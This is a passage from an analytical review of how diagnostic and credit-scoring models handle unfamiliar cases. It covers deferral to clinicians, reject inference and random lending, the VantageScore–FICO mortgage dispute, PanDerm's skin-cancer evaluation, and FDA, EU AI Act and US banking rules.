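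Hospitals also have more than one reader. Zhan (2026), in *MPD2-Router*, describes a glaucoma screening system that decides whether to defer and to which of 12 graders. It considers only graders available for that case, counts a missed glaucoma as worse than a false alarm, and is designed to avoid sending too many cases to one person. The system reduced the estimated clinical harm from errors compared with the model alone. However, only one of the three datasets, with 336 of the 899 test images, included ophthalmologists' own diagnoses. Zhan had to fill in missing decisions for other images, so the results are weak evidence of how real graders differ.

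Choosing between the model and a person also discards one of two opinions. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that can also combine them. Combining them might suit cases where the model and the person are both fairly good for different reasons, but it saves the person no reading time there.

### Why unfamiliar cases remain a problem

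In theory, the deferral rule always refers a patient with an unlisted disease, as Chow's rule does. But the system has to estimate the probabilities from past cases, which contain no examples of the disease.

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a disease absent from the tuning cases, and the model gives it a score of 0.02. In past cases with that score, the model was right more often than the clinician, so CoDoC accepts the answer "normal". CoDoC uses only the score, which is the same as for an ordinary healthy chest. Mozannar and Sontag's method does use the image, but "defer" is another output of the same network, so on an image unlike the training data it can be as misleading as the diagnoses.

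One answer from proponents is to retune the rule locally. Dvijotham and colleagues tested a mammography model at an American screening centre whose patients it had not been trained on, and its accuracy dropped. After CoDoC was tuned on cases from the centre, it outperformed both the model and the radiologists, and they report that as few as 40 cases were enough. CoDoC also deferred more often where the model had become less reliable. Retuning is a good answer to distribution shift, but it doesn't help with the first patient who has a new disease. Also, only 1.6% of the centre's tuning exams showed cancer, so 40 exams chosen at random would probably include one cancer or none.

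Another answer is to combine the approaches. Zhan's system uses an out-of-distribution score, the image quality and the model's uncertainty to decide whether to defer. This is sensible, but the system can protect against new diseases no better than its detector can, and detectors work poorly when a new disease looks like a familiar one. Zhan tested the system on three collections of glaucoma images, so the results don't show how it would handle a different eye disease.

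A hospital could also send every case that a detector flags to a person, without comparing the person's accuracy with the model's. For those cases, the hospital would no longer be choosing whoever is likelier to be right, and would be relying on the person to handle unfamiliar cases better than the model does.

### Why lenders find it harder to apply

Madras and colleagues mention loan approval as a possible use, but tested their method on criminal justice and health data. A lender would need to know how often its underwriters are right, but it sees repayment only for the loans the underwriters approve.

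Suppose a model would approve 200 applicants with similar files. An underwriter reviews the same applicants and approves 120, of whom six default, and refuses 80. The underwriter and the model agree on the 120, so which of them did better depends on the other 80. If all errors count equally, the underwriter did better only if more than 40 of those 80 would have defaulted, which the lender's records don't show.

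A limit like Mansouri's Γ can sometimes settle the question. Among the approved applicants, the odds of default are 6 to 114, or 1 to 19. For half of the refused applicants to default, their odds would have to be 19 times as high, which seems unlikely for people with similar files. But a default usually costs a lender much more than a missed loan. At ten times the cost, the refusals were worthwhile if the odds of default among the refused were more than 1.9 times those among the approved. An underwriter who learned something useful in an interview could plausibly achieve that ratio.

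Even with complete records, overall accuracy could rise while one group is treated worse. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on software that flags abusive tweets. The software wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.23 between the error rates. A simulated human moderator had a gap of 0.03. When a system assigned each tweet to whichever of the two seemed likelier to be right, the gap was 0.45. A lender that divided applicants between a model and its underwriters would therefore have to check the combined decisions for each group, even if it had already checked the model and the underwriters separately.

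## The view that models should be extended to cover more cases

Supporters of a fifth view would rather collect data on the cases a model doesn't cover and build broader models that include them. Thresholds, detectors, written limits and deferral rules don't extend a model's coverage. They only determine what happens to the people left out, who may be worse off as a result. An applicant without a score may get a refusal instead of a manual review, and a patient whose mole DERM excludes has to wait for a dermatologist.

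The gaps also tend to affect people who already have less access to services. VantageScore's *Approximately Five Million New Borrowers to Gain Access to Mortgage Market* reports that areas where conventional scores cover fewer people have lower incomes, fewer bank branches and larger minority populations. DERM's exclusion of palms, soles and nails similarly matters most to people with darker skin.

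However, a model can cover more cases without having learned from them. When a company drops a minimum-data rule, its model immediately covers more people, but the training data represents those people only if the developers also obtain their outcomes.

### Thirty-three million new scores

VantageScore belongs to the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Its latest widely used model, VantageScore 4.0, scores many of the files that FICO's minimum-history rule leaves out. OGMA Risk & Analytics' *Opening the Door to Homeownership* (2026) divides the newly scored into three groups:

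| Group | People | What the score relies on | Resulting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to credit | About 2 million | A file about three months old on average | 65% near prime or prime |
| Dormant file | About 24 million | Past loans and cards, with about four years since the last card activity | 77% near prime or prime |
| No loan or card account | About 7 million | Unpaid non-medical bills in collection, and public records | None above 570 |

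VantageScore (2026) attributes the extra scores to machine learning and to wider data, such as rent, phone and utility payments and changes in balances over time. FICO's *The GSE Data Is Public* (2026) replies that both scores have access to the same bureau data and that VantageScore simply applies looser criteria. FICO seems mostly right, because almost three quarters of the newly scored have dormant files, and the main change for them is probably that the model accepts older records. Accepting those records could still be a good decision, because even a four-year-old record of repaid loans is some evidence.

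The best independent count comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which sells neither VantageScore nor FICO scores. In *Methodology Update*, Haughwout, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the bank's switch to VantageScore 4.0 for its research on household debt. Nearly 33 million people gained a score, but 83% of them scored below 660, so the researchers expect a limited immediate effect on access to credit. They compared VantageScore 4.0 with an older Equifax score, not with FICO's, so the count does not directly confirm VantageScore's claim that it scores 33 million more people than FICO.

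FICO argues that a low score could even take away an applicant's chance of a manual review. The risk is greatest for the 7 million people whose files contain only negative information.

### The dispute over mortgages

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from American lenders. According to Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026), they have relied on the score now known as Classic FICO since the late 1990s. Their regulator has since approved two newer scores, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO Score 10T. According to Informative Research's *GSEs Publish FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 Historical Data*, a limited group of lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 as of July 2026, and the rest still used Classic FICO.

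VantageScore argues that scoring more people would widen access to credit. Its own study (VantageScore, 2026) found that its score would make almost 5 million more people eligible for a mortgage, which could lead to as much as $1 trillion in lending. VantageScore gives returning veterans and farmers as examples of people FICO's rule excludes. The study also found that newly scored people default about as often as others with the same score.

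OGMA's brief repeats these findings, and VantageScore promoted it as "independent research". But the brief's disclaimer attributes its figures on newly scored people to VantageScore's study. The brief names no funder, and OGMA sells advice to lenders considering VantageScore 4.0.

FICO argues that its score is more accurate. It commissioned the consulting firm Milliman to compare the two newer scores, first on credit-bureau data and then on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought. The second study, *Analysis of FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 predictive power* (Glowacki, Huff and Nunez-Magana, 2026), covers 46 million mortgages made between 2013 and 2025. One of its three measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap at any cutoff between the shares of defaulters and of other borrowers who score below it. If 70% of defaulters but only 20% of other borrowers score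 below 680, the gap at that cutoff is 50 percentage points. FICO reports that its score beat VantageScore 4.0 by over 6% on this statistic, and by over 8% on the most recent loans.

On the other side, Prosperity Now's *From Scores to Signals*, which VantageScore hosts on its website, found that VantageScore 4.0 separated high-risk from low-risk Freddie Mac borrowers better than Classic FICO did during the COVID-19 period. Default rates differed 19.6-fold between score groups under VantageScore 4.0 and 13.9-fold under Classic FICO. This doesn't contradict Milliman's result, which was for the newer FICO score.

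### Whether the released loans can settle it

Milliman's second study used data that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released on July 1, 2026, and FICO encourages everyone to repeat the analysis. According to Fannie Mae's *Historical Credit Score Files*, the data cover loans the two companies acquired between about April 2013 and September 2025. They include only borrowers who got a mortgage under the old system, which relied on Classic FICO.

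FICO's *Getting More Americans Into Homes Is the Goal* counts 1,388 loans to borrowers without a Classic FICO score among nearly 2 million loans made in the year to September 2025. An analyst could look for borrowers with a VantageScore but no FICO Score 10T, because Fannie Mae marks a missing 10T score with the code 9999. But if 1% of the 1,388 borrowers defaulted, there would be only about 14 defaults to compare across the range of scores. These borrowers may also be unusually safe, because lenders approved them for reasons other than a Classic FICO score.

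The released data can therefore show which score better ranks the borrowers both can rate, but not how newly scored people would repay. Both companies seem to accept this. VantageScore complains that the data leave out the people it wants to add, while FICO argues that the borrowers both scores can rate are the ones who matter.

FICO also cites the 1,388 loans as evidence that few unscored people want a mortgage. This evidence is weak because a system that makes it hard to borrow without a score would produce a low number anyway. FICO's better evidence is that fewer than 4% of people with dormant files apply for any kind of credit. Four percent of 24 million is nearly a million people, far fewer than VantageScore's 5 million. OGMA Risk & Analytics likewise reports that within two years, only about 15% of people with dormant files have a file that older scores can rate again. VantageScore's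 5 million are people aged 25 to 65 with a score of at least 620, whether or not they want a mortgage or could afford one.

The claim that newly scored people default no more often than others with the same score has a similar weakness. VantageScore compared default rates within narrow score bands and found no measurable difference. But only people who get a loan or card can default, so the comparison depends on the minority of newly scored people who applied for credit and got it. Their repayment is good evidence about similar applicants but weak evidence about the rest of the 33 million.

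### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap in their records with reject inference, which means estimating whether refused applicants would have defaulted and training a model on those estimates. For example, a lender with 10,000 applicants might refuse 4,000 and approve 6,000, of whom 180 (3%) default.

| Default rate if the lender had approved the refused | Defaults among the refused | Defaults among all 10,000 | Overall rate |
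|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 380 | 3.8% |
| 20% | 800 | 980 | 9.8% |

The lender's records fit both rows equally well. Any method that chooses between them has to add an assumption, and the common methods differ mainly in which one they add:

- The crudest method labels every refused applicant a defaulter, which would put the overall rate at 41.8%.
- Extrapolation fits a model to the approved borrowers, uses it to label the refused and then trains a new model on everyone. If the first model predicts a 5% default rate for the refused, the second will learn from that figure even if the true rate is 20%.
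- Parceling groups applicants by score and multiplies the default rate of the approved by a chosen factor. If 4% of the approved borrowers in a group default and the factor is 2, the method labels 8% of the refused as defaulters. Like Mansouri's Γ, the factor has to come from outside the lender's records.
- Reweighting gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the refused. A borrower who had a one-in-five chance of approval counts five times. This fails for kinds of applicants whom the lender never approves, since there is nobody to reweight.

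Researchers can rarely check guesses about whether refused applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) were able to do so in *Fighting Sampling Bias* because the online lender Monedo had approved 1,967 applications in Spain at random, including ones it would normally refuse. In the random group, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way. Monedo usually approved 20–40% of applicants, so if the two groups are comparable, roughly 73–84% of the people it refused would have fallen that far behind.

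Kozodoi and colleagues designed a more cautious form of extrapolation:

1. A detector trained on accepted borrowers removes the refused applicants who differ most from them, because guesses about these would be unreliable. It also removes the most similar ones, who would add little information.
2. A simple logistic regression predicts how a random sample of the remaining applicants would have repaid. The method keeps only the most confident predictions and adds more defaulters than good payers.
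3. A stronger model trains on the accepted borrowers and the newly labelled applicants together.
4. The process repeats until the estimated performance stops improving.

On the random group, this raised the area under the curve from 0.798 to 0.817. With approval rates of 20–40%, the share of bad loans fell from 23.9% to 22.1%. Several older methods did worse than ignoring refused applicants, and labelling them all as defaulters raised the share of bad loans to 31.4%. In simulations with known outcomes, the new method recovered only about a quarter of the performance lost by training only on accepted borrowers.

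The larger benefit came from using guessed outcomes to evaluate a model. A lender that tests its model only on accepted borrowers will overestimate its performance. Kozodoi and colleagues assigned refused applicants random outcomes, drawn using probabilities from an existing scorecard, then measured the model's performance on all applicants and averaged over many draws. The typical error in the estimated area under the curve fell from 0.123 to 0.011. They estimated that using this better evaluation to choose how many applicants to approve would add about $29 in profit for an average loan of $375, compared with $3 from better training.

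Reject inference seems most useful for showing a lender that its model is less accurate than it looks. A rough estimate of how refused applicants would have repaid can be enough for this, even if it is too inaccurate to improve the model's predictions for them much.

### Staying close to the approved borrowers

Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, propose a method based mainly on caution about unfamiliar applicants. It trains one detector on borrowers who repaid and another on borrowers who defaulted. It labels a refused applicant as belonging to one of these groups only if that group's detector classifies them as similar and the prediction model's output for them is among its most confident. Each round adds about 1,000 of these applicants to the training data and retrains the model.

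Ribeiro and Raimundo tested it on LendingClub applications from 2009 to 2012. A model trained only on approved borrowers had the highest area under the curve in most years, though the new method usually came within 1%. The new method did best in most years on a measure based on "kickout":

kickout = (share of accepted defaulters the new model refuses) − (share of accepted good payers it refuses)

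If the old model accepts 10 defaulters and 90 good payers, and the new one refuses 5 of those defaulters and 9 of those good payers, the kickout is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. But the new model then gives those 14 loans to other applicants, some of whom the lender had previously refused. Nobody knows whether those previously refused applicants would have repaid, and kickout doesn't count their defaults. A high kickout is therefore weak evidence that the new model would lose less money.

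Two other choices limit what the test can show. LendingClub recorded only nine characteristics for refused applicants and 151 for approved ones, so Ribeiro and Raimundo filled in the missing characteristics from similar approved borrowers. This probably made the refused applicants look more like approved borrowers than they were. They also chose a 20% default rate for the applicants they added, so the method could not estimate the true rate.

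More fundamentally, a method that labels only familiar applicants can't do much to extend a model to unfamiliar ones. The restriction is sensible, because labels for very different people would be little more than guesses. But LendingClub's model has the least information about the applicants furthest below the company's minimum score.

### Bank-account data

Lenders can also collect more information about each applicant. Bank-account records show income, savings and spending, which a traditional credit file leaves out. These records could help a model assess people who have never borrowed and distinguish between applicants whose credit files look the same.

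Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a FinRegLab study that JPMorgan Chase and Capital One funded, measured the benefit. They linked credit files to bank-account data and compared the models' predictions with repayment on accounts that people opened in 2018 and 2019. In one simulation, a lender approved anyone whose predicted risk was below a strict 3% cutoff:

| Model | Area under the curve | Approval rate |
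|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit file only | 0.865 | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression, credit file and bank data | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| Machine learning, credit file only | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| Machine learning, credit file and bank data | 0.885 | 68.2% |

Bank data helped, but switching to machine learning helped about five times as much. The small benefit from bank data is unsurprising, since most people in the sample already had substantial credit history. Zhao and Cochran believe the benefit would have been larger if the sample had included more people with little or no credit history, but say their data can't establish this. The study is therefore good evidence of a modest gain for ordinary applicants, but it provides little evidence about the people for whom supporters most want to use bank data.

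Bank data also can't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Lending to a few people at random

The most direct way to find out how often refused applicants would default is to lend to some of them. The lender with 4,000 refused applicants could approve 200 of them at random. About 10 of the 200 would default if the true default rate among the refused is 5%, and about 40 would if it is 20%. Chance alone is very unlikely to obscure a difference that large, so the lender could distinguish the two cases with one small experiment, which it could not do from its existing records.

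The cost of lending to applicants a lender would normally refuse depends on how many of them default. Suppose the lender makes 200 such loans, earning $50 on each one that is repaid and losing $500 on each default. If 5% default, it earns $9,500 and loses $5,000, for a profit of $4,500, and learns that it had been turning away good customers. If 20% default, it earns $8,000 and loses $20,000, for a net loss of $12,000, and learns that its refusals were mostly justified.

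Lending at random harms borrowers too. At Monedo, about 1,300 of the 1,967 people who got a loan at random fell at least three months behind on payments. A lender could reduce the harm by making the loans small, or by lending only to applicants just below its cutoff, but the second option would reveal nothing about applicants with lower scores.

Random lending is also better for estimating averages than for learning about rare groups. If 1% of the refused have recently arrived from abroad, a sample of 200 will include about two of them. A lender that wants to serve such a group would have to deliberately choose more of its members and accept the risk. Even so, random lending is the only approach here that gives a lender real outcomes for people it would otherwise refuse. Kozodoi and colleagues could identify the weaknesses of older methods only because Monedo had tried it.

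### A broader model for skin lesions

Dermatologists can often learn the right answer from a biopsy, without taking such a risk. Developers have used this advantage to build much broader models. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PanDerm, a foundation model, meaning a large network that first learns from a broad collection of data and then adapts to particular tasks. Its developers trained it on over 2 million images from 11 institutions, mostly without needing diagnoses. The images included ordinary photographs, pictures taken through a dermoscope, whole-body photographs and microscope slides.

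PanDerm matched or beat earlier models on 28 benchmarks, often with a tenth of the usual labelled data. Its performance improved as the training collection grew from 0.8 million to 1.8 million images.

A harder test followed in June 2026. Anriot, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, compared two versions of PanDerm and an older neural network with 652 physicians. They assembled 1,117 cases and deliberately included rare and atypical tumours. Each case had at least one ordinary photograph, one dermoscope image and details about the patient, and the image quality varied as it does in a clinic. The physicians completed 1,092 tests of 100 cases each. The main measure was how often a reader chose the right one of nine diagnostic categories:

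| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm with photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| Physicians with less than 3 years of experience | 68.2% |
| PanDerm with dermoscope images only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with more than 10 years of experience | 74.2% |

The 68.2% probably refers to physicians with one to three years of experience, since the average for all physicians was lower. The better version of PanDerm performed about as well as physicians with three to ten years of experience. It beat the older network by 15.5 points, but some of that improvement may come from its newer design rather than its broader training.

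The results differ when the only question is whether a lesion is malignant. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that the better version of PanDerm correctly identified 94% of benign lesions, compared with 65% for physicians. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82, compared with 0.65 for physicians. By these figures, PanDerm caught only about 70% of the malignant lesions. The most experienced physicians caught the largest share. PanDerm's area under the curve was 0.91, so a lower threshold would probably have caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms.

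Giving PanDerm more information about each patient made it less accurate. In *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, McNulty (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the likely cause was a distribution shift. PanDerm had been trained on two million images, but it had learned from close-up photographs, and many of the test photographs showed the lesion from further away.

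Many of the cancers that both versions missed were on the hands and feet. Anriot and colleagues suggest that public training collections contain too few melanomas from these sites. Under a written limit like DERM's, some of these lesions would have gone to a dermatologist instead. Darker skin was also underrepresented in the test, so the results provide little evidence of how well PanDerm works on it. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) lists several of PanDerm's developers among the study's authors, so the researchers probably didn't set out to make the model look bad.

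Developers can collect more images of hands, feet and darker skin, which should shrink these gaps. The rarest diseases will take much longer. If a cancer makes up one in 10,000 suspicious lesions, a service the size of DERM, which received 117,824 lesions in 2025, would see about 12 cases a year. Collecting 100 examples would take more than eight years, and until then the model would still need a way to pass those patients to a doctor.

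## What regulators require of medical devices and lenders

None of the main American or European rules for diagnostic devices and credit models requires a model to abstain on unfamiliar cases. For medical devices, regulators rely mostly on written limits. The maker must state which patients and images the device is for, and doctors must use it accordingly. For loans, the binding rules deal mainly with what the lender must do after the model produces a result, such as explain a refusal or let the applicant ask for a human review.

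### Intended use and special controls

The FDA judges a device by the use its maker states for it. Makers of most diagnostic software submit a "510(k)" to show that the new device is as safe and effective as one already on the market with the same intended use. The FDA can also set binding requirements, called special controls, for every device of a given type.

The Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) contains the special controls for software that helps dermatologists, and other doctors trained in skin cancer, to assess suspicious lesions. The main ones are:

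- Doctors must classify lesions more accurately with the device than without it.
- The device by itself must catch at least 90% of lesions that are likely to spread, such as melanomas, unless the maker can justify a lower figure on clinical grounds.
- Tests must cover the ages, body sites and skin types of the intended patients, and the maker must analyse the device's accuracy by subgroup.
- The label must describe the patients in the training data, and name any groups for whom the device may work less well or on whom the maker has not validated it.
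- The label must also warn doctors not to use the device as a standalone diagnostic or to confirm a diagnosis.

These controls make it hard for a maker to conceal poor results on a large group of patients. For a group too small to test properly, the maker may be able to comply by disclosing the gap on the label. Meeting the 90% requirement is also weak evidence that a device detects rare cancers. Suppose a test includes 200 dangerous lesions, five of a type absent from the training data. The device could miss all five, along with 15 others, and still pass.

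DermaSensor belongs to a separate device type, for doctors without training in skin cancer. According to the FDA's *Product Classification*, these devices also serve as a second reader, after a doctor has found a lesion suspicious.

Radiology triage programs such as SmartChest are subject to special controls in section 892.2080 of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The maker must test the software on enough cases from important subgroups, including patients with related diseases and scans made with different equipment. The software's label must list the requirements for input images and the situations in which the software may fail. The regulation does not require the software to reject unsuitable images, so SmartChest's maker, Milvue, went beyond the requirements by making it reject side views.

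The main protection for patients is that triage software can't remove a scan from the radiologist's queue. If the software overlooks a disease absent from its training data, a radiologist still reads the scan at the usual time. The patient loses only the faster reading, though that can matter in an emergency. ChestLink would not fit this device type because it reports some normal films without a radiologist.

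### Why the FDA wants both tests and doctors

The FDA allows only trained doctors to use the first type of skin device because they can select lesions that match the instructions and the studies behind them. It also considers a wrong output less dangerous when a doctor makes the diagnosis than when the software works alone.

In 2022 the FDA asked its advisory panel about moving these devices from the strictest regulatory class to a lighter one, and most members wanted more evidence of how the devices perform in ordinary use. The FDA reclassified the devices in 2026 but required makers to study them after clearance, a requirement it can waive if the earlier evidence is strong enough. It generally expects makers to enrol all the patients within three years of agreeing on a study plan. Good evidence for patients in rare groups may therefore arrive only after doctors have used a device for several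 years.

In April 2026, the FDA refused a request from Harrison.ai, the company behind Annalise, to exempt four types of radiology software from review before sale under certain conditions (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists can readily detect important changes in such software by looking at the images. The FDA answered that a doctor may not know whether an output is right until after it has led to a misdiagnosis. For example, it often takes a biopsy to establish whether a suspicious area on a screening mammogram is cancer. RSNA similarly warned that radiology software may fail silently, through missed findings or delayed diagnoses.

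The FDA's records also support reviewing products before sale. Over several years, the agency put every application in one product category on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applications came from makers that already had a similar product on the market.

However, the FDA's answer to Harrison.ai weakens the agency's case for relying on doctors. If a radiologist often can't tell that an output is wrong, putting the radiologist in charge won't reliably prevent the software's confident errors on unfamiliar diseases. The radiologist can still keep children's scans away from software meant for adults and form an independent opinion of each scan. These safeguards help only if the radiologist knows the software's limits and isn't swayed by its answer.

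### Changes after clearance

A device maker needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For skin devices, the FDA's examples of such changes include expanding the training data and changing the cutoffs that determine the output. A maker that wants its model to abstain more often, or wants to train it on more photographs of the soles of the feet, may therefore need a new clearance even if it considers the change an improvement.

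Such a review takes time, but it is justified because new training data can make a model worse on familiar cases, and a stricter threshold can send doctors more cases than they can handle. The FDA is even more cautious about software that keeps learning while in use. It believes such software would very likely raise new safety questions, which would prevent it from qualifying by comparison with the existing skin devices.

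A device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes and how the maker will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI devices. In June 2026 the FDA also created a device type for radiology software that takes measurements and has such a plan. The software's label must include a version history and explain how users will learn of changes, which gives a hospital some warning that its earlier checks may be out of date.

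The FDA's nonbinding draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the whole life of an AI device. It includes an example of a model card, which is a short summary of what a model is for and how well it performs.

### Software that advises doctors

American law excludes certain decision-support software for doctors from the definition of a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so its maker does not have to meet any of these requirements. The FDA published new guidance on this exclusion on January 6, 2026, and re-issued it on January 29.

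The exclusion does not cover software that analyses images directly, so Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, expects little effect on traditional radiology software (Carey, *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*). But according to DLA Piper (2026), the FDA will not enforce the device rules against software that summarizes a radiologist's written findings and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation.

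This distinction makes sense if a doctor can compare the recommendation with the findings. It offers less protection when the radiologist has described an unfamiliar disease as a familiar one, because the software works from that mistaken description. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA now discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, under the requirement that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA also doubts that doctors can do this when a decision is urgent. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not defined which decisions count as urgent.

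### What hospitals should monitor

Makers test a device before sale, but only the hospital sees which patients and scanners it is used with afterwards. British hospitals can follow *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists. The law requires them to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation, but most of the College's other recommendations are professional advice. The College asks each hospital to put someone in charge of monitoring and to check whether staff use the software as intended, whether it processes all the relevant images, and whether its findings are accurate.

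The College describes a hypothetical hospital that uses software to move abnormal head scans up the radiologist's list. A child arrives with bleeding in the brain, but the software is not approved for children and does not flag the scan. The radiographer notices the bleeding but assumes the software will flag the scan, so the radiologist does not see it for several hours.

In this example, the software stayed within its intended use, but the child came to harm because nobody had decided how to handle scans outside that use. The hospital then moved every child's head scan to the top of the list, whether or not it looked abnormal. This deferral rule needs only the patient's age.

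Hospitals can't always find out which patients a product suits. The College cites a study that found it unclear whether 41% of radiology devices were suitable for children, and advises hospitals to get written confirmation from the maker. If the maker has not validated a tool on children, the hospital should avoid using it on them or supervise its use closely.

Monitoring can also reveal distribution shift. The College describes a breast-screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography system tripled the share of exams that the AI software marked for recall, to nearly half. The site could detect the problem without waiting for diagnoses because the recall rate was implausibly high. The team set a new threshold for the upgraded system, and the recall rate returned to an acceptable level.

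A smaller change would be harder to spot. The College suggests tracking how often the software and radiologists disagree, and gives a rise from 3% to 8% over two audits as a reason for closer review. Disagreement rates are calculated across groups of patients, so they could reveal a new scanner's effect on hundreds of exams but probably not a single patient with an unfamiliar disease.

### European device rules and the AI Act

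The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also starts from the maker's stated use. Instructions must specify the intended patients and users, when not to use the device, and any remaining risks. Software that informs a diagnosis generally needs an assessment by an independent body before sale. The intended use can include working without a doctor, so ChestLink and Vara's software could be certified to report some normal images that way.

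The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. Medical software is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under the device rules. Systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals are also high-risk under Annex III of the Act, except those used to detect fraud. Annex III does not include systems that score companies.

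Four articles bear most directly on unfamiliar cases:

- **Article 13** requires the maker to give the system's intended purpose, accuracy and known risks, as well as its performance on particular groups where appropriate.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and override the output.
- **Article 15** requires appropriate accuracy and as much resilience to errors as possible. Makers can use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this.
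- **Article 26** requires the hospital or lender to follow the instructions and assign oversight to competent people. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

Article 15 of the Act comes closest to requiring abstention. The preamble mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. An age limit in chest software would be one example, and a detector for misdirected scans could be another. But the preamble lists such mechanisms only as a possible measure, so a maker can choose a different one. Articles 14 and 26 require human oversight of the system but don't require a person to check every case.

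None of these four articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring and August 2, 2028 for medical devices. The EU delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product laws give at least equal protection, so that device makers can skip some of the Act's requirements.

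Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This spares companies the cost of reassessing old products, but it could discourage improvements, because a lender that rebuilds an old scorecard to suit new kinds of applicants may have to meet all the requirements.

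### American guidance for banks

American bank regulators used to give explicit guidance on scoring unfamiliar applicants. In a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described improper practices its examiners had found. One was applying a model to products, groups of applicants or geographic areas for which it was not developed, without verifying that it worked there. The OCC also told banks to use models for their intended purpose and to track the results when staff overrode a score.

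The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded this bulletin on April 17, 2026. The same day, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance on models of all kinds. This guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 from 2011.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the general principle that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. A bank should therefore consider further analysis of the new use and review its controls. It should also monitor whether changes in its clients or in market conditions affect the model. However, the revised guidance no longer includes the specific warning about groups of applicants and geographic areas.

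Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a violation of the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and many online lenders are not banks.

The agencies argue for flexibility because the same model can carry different risks at different banks. For instance, a lender that uses a score only to choose which applications to read first needs fewer checks than one that uses it to refuse people automatically. This is a good argument against a fixed checklist, but a weaker one for dropping the 1997 warning, which already allowed banks to use a model on new kinds of applicants if they verified that it worked.

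A credit model's predictions are hard to verify for refused applicants, because the lender cannot observe whether they would have repaid. The new guidance recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, but does not address cases where those outcomes are missing.

The guidance also excludes simple rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it may not cover some of the rules that determine which applicants get a score.

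### Explaining a refusal in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice. The notice must give the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. A lender cannot simply state that the applicant failed to reach the required score. If the lender used a score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

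These duties apply whether a person or a model made the decision. They also cover consumers without a credit score. The sample form in Regulation B lists "no credit file" as a possible reason, which is useful because it shows applicants that the problem is a missing credit record rather than a bad one.

A lender's notice explaining a refusal is less informative when the model has scored an unfamiliar applicant. The notice might accurately list a short credit history and a high balance as the reasons for the score, but the lender doesn't have to disclose that it has no repayment records for similar people. If the lender refused an applicant because a detector had flagged the file as unusual, it would have to give a specific reason, and "unusual application" would probably be too vague.

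In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons for denying credit. In a 2023 circular, it added that ticking the closest reason on the sample form is not enough if the real reason is different. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, not from the circulars.

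### Human review of credit decisions in Europe

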